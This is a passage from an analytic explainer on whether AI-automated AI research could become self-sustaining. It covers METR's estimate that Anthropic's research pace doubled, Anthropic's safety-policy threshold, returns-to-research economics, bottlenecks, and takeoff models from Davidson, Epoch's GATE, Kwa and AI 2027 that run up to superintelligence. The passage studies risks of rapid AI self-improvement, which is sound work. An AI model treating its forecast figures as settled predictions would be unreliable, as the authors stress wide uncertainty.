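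Whether she is right depends partly on what the threshold measures. If it measures how fast capabilities improve from all causes, METR's judgement of a twofold speedup puts Anthropic at the threshold. If it measures only AI's contribution, the central estimate is closer to 1.6, and only the upper end of the plausible range exceeds 2. Either way, the measurements are much too rough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so they can't justify a safety policy that treats the two differently.

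McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He also promised a report in the coming weeks with Anthropic's own analysis of its pace and where it stood against the policy.

On 10 November, in an amendment to its stock-market listing prospectus, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It said it was relying on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, it had said that it didn't think that model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, since the system card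 concerns a single model and the announcement concerns the direction of the company's research. This also means the announcement is a forecast, made by people who can see non-public evidence, and shouldn't count as a second measurement that confirms METR's.

At the end of the month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. He also introduced an experimental rule that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research meant to make future models more capable, though it can use it for safety and security work. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* fairly objects that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule, and that Anthropic decides for itself which research counts as safety work. The 14-day hold would also do little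 to slow the feedback, because researchers can keep using the previous model during those two weeks. They would lose much by waiting only if each new model is a much better researcher than the last.

### Why a doubled pace isn't enough

Research can double in speed and still be far from self-sustaining acceleration. Acceleration is self-sustaining only if it would continue with outside inputs held fixed, and Anthropic's inputs were growing. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as an explanation for the speedup, but steady growth also contributes to progress, so we can't tell from METR's estimate what would have happened without new chips and staff.

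The same initial speed-up can also lead to very different futures. Imagine two companies whose methods used to double in efficiency every twelve months. Each gives its researchers an AI assistant, and the next doubling takes six months. After that, neither company adds people or chips. At the first company, the assistant stops improving, ideas keep getting harder to find, and the next doublings take seven months, then eight. At the second, every gain in efficiency produces a better assistant, and the next doublings take five months, then four. Only the second company's acceleration sustains itself, but an evaluator would have measured the same speed-up at both companies after the six-month doubling.

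Anthropic's record since October 2025 is mostly evidence of the first fast doubling. METR summarised it with one rate before the change and one after, and with only about a year of data it is hard to tell whether the later rate is itself rising, though there are hints that it might be. METR thinks it may have underestimated the acceleration, partly because there is evidence that some growth rates have recently increased again. The estimates also rose within weeks, from Anthropic's 1.5 and then 1.7 to METR's 1.9, but the last increase came from adding models to the data, and the figures don't measure the pace at separate dates.

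The most useful figure to measure would be how much more research gets done for each point gained on the capability index. The earlier rough calibration lacked this measurement, and the 9 per cent it used fell short of the 15 per cent needed. METR's result makes a large figure more believable, because a company whose models had no effect on its research probably wouldn't have sped up this much. But the figure can't be read from that result, because the gain came from better models, wider use of them and other causes at once. Evaluators could estimate it by comparing how much research the same team completes with the newest model and with the previous one, using the same number of chips.

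METR looked for obstacles that would stop capabilities from advancing over the next twelve months. It saw no evidence of significant ones in algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data, and it considers further acceleration a serious risk. But its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it isn't confident in its current view. Anthropic removed the analysis behind that view from the public version.

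## Would the feedback sustain itself or run into limits?

Each improvement in AI makes it more useful for a laboratory's research, but it also uses up an idea. The next idea may be harder to find, need more chips to test or depend on a person's judgement. Whether the feedback sustains itself depends on whether AI's help grows faster than the difficulty of making further improvements, and people looking at much the same evidence disagree about that.

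### How quickly do ideas run out?

Economists estimate diminishing returns using the return to research, r, which is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. If the number of researchers grows by 20 per cent a year and the efficiency of their algorithms grows by 30 per cent, r is 1.5.

In Jones's model, r is λ (how well research divides among more workers) divided by β (how quickly ideas get harder to find). After full automation, r is above one exactly when the feedback strength, E, is above one. If r is 1.5, a 1 per cent gain in efficiency makes extra AI researchers possible, and they eventually add another 1.5 per cent, so progress accelerates. If r is 0.7, they add only 0.7 per cent, and each further round adds less than the one before.

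*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) relies on estimates of r to argue that an explosion is possible. Its 22 authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Jack Clark of Anthropic. The main figures come from Ho and Whitfill (2025), who found central values of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI research, with 90 per cent credible intervals of 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2. Two of these intervals extend below 1, so progress in those subfields might slow down even if AI did all the research.

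Averaging the subfields gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so E is about 1.4. Chan and colleagues start from the recent pace, at which software improvements double training efficiency every 4.5 months. If r stays at the same level and no other bottleneck appears, each doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the last. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as today, and what now takes a year would take about five weeks.

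The λ of 1.40 looks too high. It implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, although people in a larger workforce tend to duplicate each other's work. The historical data come from years when compute was also growing rapidly, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from chips. If researchers accounted for only half the measured effect, r with a fixed number of chips would be about 0.7, and progress would slow down.

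Even if this value of r is right, the timing is uncertain. With the same r but a λ of 0.6, each doubling would take 89 per cent as long as the last, and the pace would take about three years to increase tenfold.

Other errors could bias the estimates in either direction. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the people who published papers in a field, which leaves out contributors from neighbouring fields. Most estimates ignore improvements made after pretraining, so the true return could be higher. The models have been checked only against growth of a few per cent a year, far below the growth an explosion would involve.

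The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas are more doubtful. According to Noahpinion, they found that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last, and concluded from their own model that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. The rising cost alone doesn't rule out an explosion, because r can be above one while ideas get harder to find.

All these values of r are for research that AI has fully automated. With partial automation, 1 per cent more AI labour adds only s per cent to total research effort, and E exceeds one only if s is greater than 1/r. That threshold is 0.72 for the average r of 1.39 given above, 0.83 for an r of 1.2, and 0.53 for an r of 1.9. If r is below one, no amount of automation is enough. Feedback from partial automation may therefore not sustain itself, and several bottlenecks could keep s too low.

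### More researchers, the same chips

Whether a shortage of chips would stall the feedback depends largely on whether research labour and experiments are substitutes or complements. They are substitutes if plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other, and complements if each is of little use without the other.

Suppose AI multiplies a laboratory's research labour by 100 while its compute for experiments stays the same, and suppose labour and experiments mattered equally at the start.

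| How labour and experiments combine | Total research effort (before = 1) | Value of s afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Either can replace the other (their average) | 50.5 | 0.99 |
| Each can partly replace the other (square root of their product) | 10 | 0.5 |
| Each has to wait for the other (Amdahl's law) | 1.98 | 0.01 |

Only the first row has s above 0.72. In the second, the laboratory does ten times as much research as before, but its progress still isn't self-sustaining at these values of λ and β. In the third, a hundredfold increase in labour less than doubles the effort, and another hundredfold increase would add almost nothing.

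Chan and colleagues cite Whitfill and Wu (2025), whose work suggests that a software-driven explosion is impossible if experiments need proportionally more compute as the largest training runs grow. For example, an experiment might be informative only if it uses 1 per cent of the compute of the largest run. If better algorithms double what each chip can achieve, the largest run becomes effectively twice as big, and the experiment must double in size too. The laboratory can then run only as many experiments as before, and its growing number of AI researchers have to share them.

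Nobody knows whether useful experiments have to grow in this way. A small test may reveal little about what works at full size. But researchers can already predict some things about large training runs from very small ones, and AI might help them improve those predictions. AI researchers could also look for methods that use less compute or need no experiments at all.

The doubled pace at Anthropic came without faster growth in its training compute. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that this counts against the most extreme view of the bottleneck, that extra labour barely helps unless compute grows faster too. But Davidson finds it more plausible that compute limits research to several times today's pace, and the doubling doesn't test that. For example, if experiments take up a fifth of research time and can't go any faster, Amdahl's law limits the speed-up to a factor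 of five, so a laboratory could double its pace without showing any sign of that limit.

Like Cunningham and colleagues, Davidson also worries about algorithms that work well only in very large training runs. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks over the next twelve months, and Davidson counts that as slight evidence against this worry.

### Choosing what to try

Human judgement could be a bottleneck even with unlimited chips. New Things Under the Sun's *What if we could automate invention?* (2022) explains a result from a 2019 paper by Aghion, Jones and Jones on how automating invention would affect economic growth. Growth accelerates without limit only if machines do all the work of invention. If people still have to do some of it, and that part is important enough, growth is steady.

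People may still have to choose what to work on. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Fifteen of them distinguished coming up with research ideas from carrying them out, and they often expected AI to have more trouble coming up with ideas. Two thought the hard part was telling good ideas from bad ones, since a model can easily produce thousands. A PhD student pointed out that most research ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, while models tend to learn what is typical.

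Nathan Lambert makes a similar argument in *Lossy self-improvement*. He expects AI to become central to developing new models, but thinks more and more of the benefit will be lost to friction. Agents are good at improving one measurable thing, such as a model's error on a test set, whereas the best researchers make many ideas work together. He estimates that over 90 per cent of the difficulty in post-training, the stages after pretraining, lies in getting the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance without making the model worse at something else. AutoML, software that searched automatically for better network designs and settings, caused great excitement during his PhD but never changed his job.

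AutoML is a weak precedent because it could only search among options that people had set up, while current agents write code, run experiments and read the results. Lambert accepts that language models will do more than AutoML did, but he doesn't expect them to replace top researchers soon. He also expects progress to look more linear than exponential, but that prediction is hard to test without knowing the scale. A straight line on the Epoch Capabilities Index, for instance, is compatible with exponential growth in algorithmic efficiency.

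Chan and colleagues report that AI systems can predict better than human experts which research ideas will work, at least in some situations. Dwarkesh Patel, whom Noahpinion quotes, goes further and compares AI research to mathematics. AI became superhuman in domains where developers could check its answers and let it practise thousands of times, and he says AI research has the same properties. That seems right for making code faster, but less so for deciding which of ten promising methods should get a month of a company's chips. Such decisions give much less practice, because each check takes a lot of computing and the company never finds out how most of the alternatives would have done.

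Research doesn't have to be automated all at once, and companies have strong reasons to automate whatever is holding them back. One professor in the interviews said that once humans became the bottleneck, companies would try to remove them "by all means". In theory, fast enough automation can offset such bottlenecks, but Chan and colleagues say there is no empirical data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much those tasks would limit progress.

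### Can millions of agents replace a few good researchers?

If AI could do expert research at today's running costs, there would be no shortage of researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough chips to generate about 10 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, a day. In one test of AI research skills, models used about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours. At that rate, the chips could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers (plausibly 2 million to 200 million), compared with the thousands that leading AI companies employ.

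Lambert doubts that anyone could make good use of so many agents. A researcher can gain a lot by directing three or four, he says, but few people can find useful work for 30 or 40 every day, and hardly anyone could for 300 or 400. He expects AI managers to run into the same problem. Like Salvaggio, he expects copies of one model to repeat each other's ideas, so the ten-thousandth agent may add very little.

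The futurist Ramez Naam, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, distinguishes speed from the ability to solve harder problems. A thousand agents can work through a long list of problems faster than one. But in the experiments he reviews, adding agents quickly stops helping with problems that a single agent can't solve, and the gains are far smaller than those assumed in forecasts of an explosion. His most dramatic comparison is unreliable because it extends curves from around a hundred agents to a billion. The gains may also depend heavily on the problem, since many people credit a large group of agents with OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is famous in mathematics.

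If many ordinary researchers can't replace one brilliant one, running more copies of a model helps less and improving the model helps more. Chan and colleagues list this as a reason the usual models may underestimate r, because in those models a capability gain is worth only a proportional increase in the number of researchers. Naam's evidence is therefore a good reason to expect little from a billion copies of today's models, but a much weaker reason to expect little from a better model.

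### Running short of data or time

Developers trained early language models mainly on text from the internet. After 2028, the supply of that text is on track to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. Five of the 25 researchers interviewed named data as a possible limit, and one worker at an AI company said data determines how far self-improvement can go. People may also struggle to provide useful examples for a system that outperforms them.

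Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes how optimists expect AI to get around a shortage of training data. A model can invent mathematics problems and attempt them, and its successor can learn from only the answers that pass a check. Developers can also build simulated environments where a model practises and earns rewards. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, mastered the game in four hours of training. The optimists then expect AI researchers to find a way for models to learn from as few examples as people need, which would make the data shortage matter much less. The article suggests this will probably require a new approach.

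AI research is well placed to avoid a data shortage because an agent can change a training program, run it and measure the result. Data is harder to get in biology, where cells take time to grow and experiments on them give noisy results. A shortage of data may therefore do less to slow AI's progress at AI research than to limit how useful that progress is in other fields. Hanson writes in *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, a post on Overcoming Bias about recent gains, that even if an AI industry kept improving at mathematics and coding, it might have little near-term effect on society unless its systems also improved at most other jobs.

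Training also takes time, and the largest runs can last three months or more. At ten times today's pace, algorithmic efficiency would double about every two weeks. Methods would improve about a hundredfold during a three-month run, so the finished model would be far out of date before anyone used it. The calculation that gave a tenfold pace after 17 months does not include this delay.

A company could respond by making its runs shorter. If methods were a hundred times as efficient, it could train an equally capable model on the same chips in about a day, but the whole gain would go to saving time rather than improving the model. It could also keep improving an existing model after pretraining, which is quicker. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either approach can go. A minimum training time would rule out infinite growth, as Ord showed, but it wouldn't prevent each generation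 from being a bigger step than the last.

### What AI researchers expected

Field and colleagues interviewed AI researchers in August and September 2025. Most participants expected AI to go from assisting programmers to doing research by itself, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. But in 16 of the 25 interviews, participants raised technical doubts about explosive growth. They mentioned compute most often as a possible limit, in 11 interviews.

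Researchers at leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. People at the companies had seen unreleased systems and watched earlier objections turn out to be wrong. But companies also attract believers and have investors to impress. Academics told the interviewers that their field rewards scepticism and that talking about an intelligence explosion could make them look like cranks. One professor, however, said he saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student.

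These interviews are better evidence of what researchers argue about than of how many hold each view. The team invited 182 people and 25 agreed, some of whom the team had found through other participants or personal contacts. One author identified the themes alone, and Claude sorted the participants' positions for the charts. The answers are also out of date. Some participants described systems that could handle software tasks of one or two hours. Chan and colleagues, writing a year later, say the best systems can do AI research tasks that take experts hours to days. That should affect views on whether AI can do the work, though not necessarily views on compute or data.

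### Is the loop five to ten times too weak?

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), Naam estimates that the feedback would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He accepts that AI already helps to improve itself, and he expects very rapid progress. But he argues that AI research has diminishing returns at several steps, so better AI and exponentially growing resources may be needed just to maintain the current pace. Fully automating the research wouldn't remove those diminishing returns.

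Cunningham and colleagues' rough calibration suggests a much smaller gap. They estimate the product that has to exceed one at about 0.6, so the feedback would have to be about 1.7 times stronger. Naam's figure is between 0.1 and 0.2, if it refers to the same product. At those values, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would make research only 1.5 to 3 per cent more productive, and the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8 would have made it 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive.

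Anthropic's employees reported a fourfold gain, which is probably too high. METR's central figures imply that research sped up by a factor of about 1.6, with help from models newer than Opus 4.8. Research productivity must have risen by more than that, because part of the progress comes from growing compute. The true value therefore probably lies between Naam's range and the employees' figure. On this comparison, Naam seems to overstate how far the feedback falls below the threshold, but it would still be below it.

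He also takes OpenAI's data on research tasks as evidence that AI can automate only short parts of the process. But people often having to step in doesn't show how much time AI saves. An agent that gets stuck five hours into an eight-hour task may still have saved its user most of a workday. Partial feedback depends on that time saved, whether or not the agent finishes without help.

Naam's claim that there was no sign of acceleration has held up less well. He made it in September, two months before METR reported the doubled pace at Anthropic. But a single jump in pace is compatible with weak feedback, so he could still be right about the threshold.

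In October, before METR published its findings, Naam repeated that the feedback was "probably too weak" and said he would keep updating his conclusion as the data changed. Noahpinion's November summary of the debate includes METR's results but presents Naam's argument without revision.

Davidson divides the loop into three steps: better AI provides more research labour, more labour produces more total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. After METR's report, he considered the first step much stronger than he had thought, the second slightly stronger and the third a bit stronger. He calls this a moderate update towards an intelligence explosion, and thinks it "could still go either way". His reasoning also shows that METR's result is hard to dismiss completely, because anyone who doubts that AI caused the faster progress has to either attribute it to faster growth in other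 inputs or accept that research effort produces more progress than expected.

Hanson adds another possible explanation, a shift of training compute towards reinforcement learning, which could produce a year of fast progress that doesn't continue. At the other extreme, Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Most of this debate is about whether the acceleration will compound, since diminishing returns and bottlenecks might prevent it.

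Chan and colleagues conclude that AI hasn't yet raised research productivity enough to trigger an explosion, but that newer systems are probably getting close. They rely on the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, so their conclusion isn't independent support for the narrower gap. They want companies to report how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI labour. If outsiders could track this spending and progress from each model to the next, they could start to estimate how well AI labour makes up for scarce chips and people.

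## How do models based on compute and automation trace the path?

Until companies publish such figures, forecasters have to assume how much AI labour adds to research and work out what follows. In several of their models, AI speeds up research gradually, and there is no moment when someone switches on a self-improving system. As compute grows, AI can do a few more tasks, which speeds up research a little, and that research lets the same compute accomplish more. The importance of this feedback varies between models, mainly because they differ in what else drives progress.

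### From money to faster research

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, asked how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks to 100 per cent. A cognitive task is any part of a job that the brain does or that someone could do remotely, so even a plumber's work includes some. Davidson weighted the tasks by their economic value in 2020. AI counts as able to automate a task if companies would profit from using it, could reorganise the work within a year, and had enough chips to replace everyone doing the task.

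He called this interval "takeoff", although it ends roughly where takeoff in the usual sense begins. He admitted that the 20 per cent starting point was fairly arbitrary. One success, such as self-driving cars, might be enough to reach 5 per cent, and at 50 per cent AI might already be transforming the economy. He estimated that AI could add about $10 trillion a year to world output at 20 per cent.

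His model starts with spending. Companies and governments pay for chips, for research into better chips and for research into better algorithms. These combine into "effective compute", which counts computing power by what it can achieve with the algorithms of the day:

effective compute = algorithmic efficiency × calculations per dollar × dollars spent

If each of the three doubles, the largest training run becomes eight times as big in effective terms.

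The next step is to estimate what share of tasks AI can do with a given amount of training compute. Davidson's best guess was that an AI able to do every cognitive task would take 10^36 calculations to train with the algorithms of 2020, and that one able to do 20 per cent would take 10^32. That is a gap of a factor of 10,000, though he thought anything from a factor of 10 to a factor of 100 million was plausible. He had little evidence for the size of the gap. GPT-3 took about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and he guessed that crossing the gap might take two more jumps of that size, or a factor of about 100,000. Comparing people's brain sizes with their IQ scores suggested a factor of 100 or less.

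The last step is from automating tasks to speeding up research. By Amdahl's law, research can go twice as fast once AI does half the tasks. Davidson also let AI do far more work on its half than people did, which partly makes up for the shortage of human work on the other half. With unlimited AI labour, that could raise the gain from 2 times to 8 times. By the same reasoning, the gain at 75 per cent automation is between 4 and 64 times. Faster research then improves chips and algorithms, and a richer economy buys more chips, so AI can do more tasks.

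He included some bottlenecks. Chip research needs laboratories and machinery, and he guessed that unlimited AI researchers without any extra equipment could speed it up only about 100-fold. Algorithm research needs compute for experiments, which can limit its progress in the same way.

The closest the model comes to a sudden change is when AI can do about 6 per cent of cognitive tasks. Investors then "wake up" to its potential and spend much more. The share of the world's AI chips used by the largest training run roughly triples every year until it reaches a cap, while global spending on those chips doubles about every three years. This increases investment but doesn't give the AI any new ability to improve itself.

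### A forecast from 2023

Davidson ran the model 10,000 times with different assumptions. The median takeoff lasted about three years. Takeoff lasted less than ten months in a tenth of the runs and more than 12 years in another tenth. The median year in which AI could automate all cognitive tasks was 2043.

In the simulations, progress can speed up sharply without any new mechanism. The table gives median doubling times in the years before full automation.

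| Years before full automation | Doubling time of algorithmic efficiency | Doubling time of world output |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9 years | 21.1 years |
| 5 | 2.4 years | 8.4 years |
| 2 | 1.2 years | 2.4 years |
| 1 | 0.2 years | 0.7 years |

The pace of algorithmic progress changes little during the first five of these years, although the feedback is already operating. In the last year covered by the table, progress becomes six times as fast. Davidson warned that the figures for world output probably rise too fast, because he assumed that companies use each new AI as soon as it exists.

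The 2043 date reflects assumptions Davidson made at the time. He assumed that algorithmic efficiency was doubling every two and a half years, deliberately slower than the one to two years that most measurements then suggested. He said a faster rate would bring the date forward by two to five years. Chan and colleagues now put the doubling time at 4.5 months. Davidson also assumed that AI could do less than 1 per cent of the economy's tasks in 2023.

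The length of takeoff depended most on the compute needed to train an AI that can do everything, and next on the size of the gap. When Davidson lowered his median estimate of the training requirement from about 10^36 calculations to about 10^31, the median date moved from 2043 to 2033 and takeoff shortened to 1.7 years. Nobody knows the true requirement, so the model alone can't narrow the date much.

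The model also assumes that, with enough compute, improved versions of current methods would suffice. It can't be used to test that assumption, and a sceptic who thinks those methods lack something essential would reject the model. Davidson left out the supply of training data too, and he gave sudden jumps in capability about a 6 per cent chance. To allow for such jumps and for delays in using AI, he kept the three-year median but widened his forecast, giving a one in five chance that takeoff would last more than ten years.

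### What the feedback added

Davidson also estimated how long takeoff would take if people developed AI but used it only for demonstrations. A simple calculation gives eight years, and the full model, which includes more obstacles to human research, gives about 12. When AI is put to use, the full model's best guess falls to about five years. The demonstration-only case removes two feedback loops at once, because AI in the model speeds up research and also makes the economy grow, which pays for more chips. We therefore can't tell how many of the seven years saved come from faster research.

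These figures measure how long the last stretch takes, but forecasters of transformative AI also need to know when it ends. Davidson addressed this by comparing his results with "biological anchors", an earlier method that predicts AI's arrival date from the compute needed to train it. He estimated that help from less capable AI, again including its effect on the economy, brought the date forward by about six years. With his best-guess parameters, full automation arrives in 2044, so the feedback shortened the wait considerably, but most of it remained.

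A slower takeoff can also mean that full automation arrives earlier. Suppose training an AI that can do every task takes a fixed amount of compute. If an AI that can do 20 per cent of tasks takes much less compute to train, it arrives early and has many years to help with the remaining work. If it takes nearly as much, AI is of little use until just before it can do everything, and people have to do almost all the work themselves. In this model, then, weak but useful AI is a reason to expect full automation sooner, contrary to the view that progress doesn't count until a system can improve itself.

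### A feedback loop made of money

*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of the world economy, uses Davidson's idea of a gap but links AI to research differently. An imaginary planner divides the world's output among consumption, ordinary investment, chips, and research into chips and algorithms to make people as well off as possible over time. Users choose the assumptions and see how output, investment and automation develop, so the model is more a tool for comparing scenarios than a forecast.

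The share of tasks that AI can do starts to rise when effective compute reaches a set level. It then rises by the same amount with each tenfold increase in compute, until AI can do every task. If full automation takes 10,000 times as much compute as that starting level, each tenfold increase automates another quarter of the tasks that were left at the start. AI can also do harder tasks by working on them for longer. In one of Epoch AI's examples, allowing 100 times as much compute per task has the same effect as a training run ten times as large.

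Epoch AI chooses the starting share so that compute spending in the model, as a fraction of world output, matches real spending. This is a reasonable way to fit an economic model, but it gives little evidence of how much AI research today's systems can do.

Automation raises output by adding "digital workers" to the tasks AI can do. Tasks that still need people limit output, though less if displaced workers can move into them easily. After full automation, the economy can add digital workers by building more chips, much as it adds machinery.

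The planner can spend some of the extra output on research. Better algorithms immediately make every existing chip more useful, while better chip designs help only as factories produce new chips. But GATE measures research input in money and doesn't track how many of the researchers are AI systems, so more capable AI doesn't directly increase the amount of research each dollar buys. Epoch AI chose this partly for simplicity, and argues that total spending becomes a more suitable measure as research relies less on people. GATE also keeps the economy's general productivity constant, which leaves out any gains from AI doing research in other fields.

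GATE is therefore mainly a model of the economic loop. An acceleration in GATE doesn't require an AI that does its own research. The loop is slowed because expanding the supply of chips quickly is expensive, about 30 per cent of the compute stock wears out or becomes obsolete each year, and algorithms improve more slowly as they approach a ceiling.

According to Epoch AI, the speed of automation depends mainly on the gap and on the total compute that full automation requires. Users can also make the planner underestimate the benefits of research, as private companies might when competitors copy their discoveries. The planner then spends less on research, and both chips and algorithms improve more slowly. Epoch AI's description of this setting doesn't give the size of the effect.

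Another setting makes the planner unsure whether automation will level off before AI can do everything, which can delay investment. This setting changes only the planner's beliefs, and Epoch AI still assumes that AI eventually reaches full automation. GATE can help work out how such an AI would affect the economy, but it is not evidence that one is possible.

### Starting after the research is automated

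Davidson returned to the subject in 2025 with Houlden in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*. The paper examines what happens once AI has taken over AI research, in a scenario where the supply of chips isn't growing and any acceleration has to come from better algorithms.

The size and speed of such an explosion depend on how much research speeds up at the start, on the returns to research, and on how far algorithms can improve before they reach a limit. As in Jones's model, the returns determine whether progress accelerates at all.

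An explosion can go much further in only a little more time. In the earlier example with a feedback strength of 1.2, a laboratory's methods became a thousand times as efficient in 2.9 years. The explosion ends there if a thousandfold gain is the limit. If the limit is a millionfold gain, the second thousandfold gain takes less than nine more months, provided progress doesn't slow down on the way.

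Davidson and Houlden's estimates of this limit are the most speculative part of their work. The estimates came from interviews with people who guessed how far AI could surpass the efficiency of the human brain, followed by comments from reviewers. In a discussion of the paper, one author accepted that the true uncertainty was "way bigger" than the range used in the simulations. A wider range would give more weight to very dramatic explosions, but it would not make an explosion start any sooner.

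The model therefore can't predict when AI will take over the research, and without the feedback, there would be nothing left to model. If partly automated research is enough for transformative AI, the change could be well under way before the point where this model starts.

### Research that never needs to be fully automated

Thomas Kwa's model, published as METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), covers the period before that handover. It simplifies the forecasting model behind *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), reducing 33 parameters to eight, and took him about 15 hours to build and write up. Its central equation is

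rate of improvement = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

L is human research labour, f is the share of research tasks that AI has automated, C is compute, and S is algorithmic efficiency. People work only on the tasks AI can't do, so more automation leaves more people for each remaining task. The exponent α determines how much that helps, ζ determines how much more compute helps, and β has the same meaning as in Jones's model.

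The share of work automated, f, follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. Kwa assumed that going from 50 to 73 per cent automation takes about 4.5 to 67 times as much effective compute. Each further increase by the same factor cuts the work left for people by more than half, but never to zero.

He put f at between 25 and 50 per cent in January 2026, which would make researchers 1.33 to 2 times as productive. He also assumed that algorithmic efficiency was rising fivefold a year, that compute would grow 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly after that, and that the research workforce would double every year until 2029. He called these assumptions educated guesses, drawn from other models and from asking around.

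In the median simulation, AI automates 99 per cent of AI research during 2032 (Kwa gives both the middle and the end of the year). In most simulations, research output by 2035 is 300 to 3,000 times its starting level. Kwa describes this as clearly transformative AI, but the model covers only AI research, so it takes a further argument to conclude that automated research would transform the economy.

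The date depends most on how quickly ideas get harder to find and how much more compute each step of automation requires. Kwa thinks 99 per cent automation would be delayed beyond 2036 only if both values were pessimistic. Kwa's range of dates is narrower than Davidson's, partly because Kwa starts with research that AI has already partly automated. The date could change a lot if the starting share of automation is wrong or the remaining tasks are much harder than the curve implies.

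Kwa's assumptions also keep the feedback below the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. The feedback strength implied by his equation is about 0.4 with every parameter at the middle of its range, and it stays below 0.94 even with the most favourable combination. Algorithmic efficiency still grows enormously because people keep adding chips and staff. In the model, research therefore becomes almost completely automated without an intelligence explosion or a system that does all the work itself.

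### Taking AI's help away

Kwa hasn't published a run without the feedback, but his equations are simple enough for a rough calculation. With every parameter at the middle of its range, AI becomes able to do 99 per cent of AI research early in 2033, slightly later than his median. If laboratories keep training better models but never let AI contribute more to their research than it did in January 2026, AI reaches the same level about nine months later. If human labour matters as much as Kwa's range allows, the delay is about 15 months.

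The effect is small because labour counts for much less than compute in the model. In the middle of the range, doubling the number of people on each remaining task speeds up research by only about 16 per cent. Even with 99 per cent of tasks automated, research is less than three times as fast as it would be without AI.

The middle of Kwa's ranges gives a research speed-up of about 1.2 for October 2026, while METR's central figures for Anthropic imply about 1.6. AI probably helps more than the first figure suggests, so a nine-month delay is probably too short.

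The four models answer the same questions quite differently.

| Model | Is automation gradual? | Is there a threshold? | Where do current systems stand? | What if research feedback is weaker or absent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson (2023) | Yes | Spending jumps when AI can do 6% of tasks | Below 1% of economic tasks in 2023 | Takeoff lasts about 12 years instead of 5, with the economic feedback removed too |
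| *GATE* | Yes | Automation starts to rise at a set level of compute | At a share chosen to match spending on compute | Lower perceived returns reduce research spending and slow progress |
| Davidson and Houlden | AI has already taken over research at the start | Returns to research must be high enough | Before the model's starting point | No explosion |
| Kwa | Yes, but never complete | None | 25–50% of AI research tasks in January 2026 | No published run; roughly 9 to 15 months' delay by the calculation above |

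Davidson's 12 years and Kwa's few months can both be right because they come from different starting points and comparisons. Davidson started with AI that did almost nothing and removed its effect on the whole economy. Kwa started with AI that already did a substantial share of research, and the calculation keeps the growth in chips and staff that he assumed.

Kwa's forecast depends mainly on that growth in chips and researchers. If laboratories stop adding both in 2029 but let AI help as much as it can, the same middle values imply that AI can do almost 90 per cent of AI research by then and takes around 80 more years to reach 99 per cent. The 80-year figure depends heavily on the chosen values, and more optimistic ones would bring 99 per cent automation before 2029. But in the middle of Kwa's ranges, stopping the growth in chips and staff delays automation by decades, compared with months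 for removing AI's help. Kwa himself says his forecast could be wrong if, for example, growth in both slows around 2030 and there are no new methods or other useful ways to spend money.

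## How do AI 2027 and its successor models trace the path?

Kwa's model simplifies a larger one by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Daniel Kokotajlo runs. In April 2025 the group published AI 2027, a scenario in which a fictional company, OpenBrain, automates its own research and has superintelligence by the end of 2027. One forecast behind the scenario covers the time until AI can take over coding at an AI company, and another covers the takeoff after that. In December 2025 the group replaced both with a single model. All of them describe progress through named milestones, but for the most part they don't predict a series of sudden events.

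### A century of research in a year

In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) assume that a "superhuman coder" exists in March 2027, as in the AI 2027 scenario. They estimate how long human researchers would need to get from each milestone to the next with no AI help and no increase in training compute. They then estimate how many times faster algorithmic progress would be with AI help at each milestone.

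| Milestone | What the AI can do | Speed-up of algorithmic progress | Time to next milestone, humans only | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | All the coding in AI research, as well as the company's best coder | 5 | 4 years, with a 15% chance of no gap | March 2027 (assumed) |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The whole job of the best human AI researcher | 25 | 19 years | July 2027 |
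| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, vastly better than the best human | 250 | 95 years | November 2027 |
| Artificial superintelligence | Every cognitive task, vastly better than the best human | 2,000 | | April 2028 |

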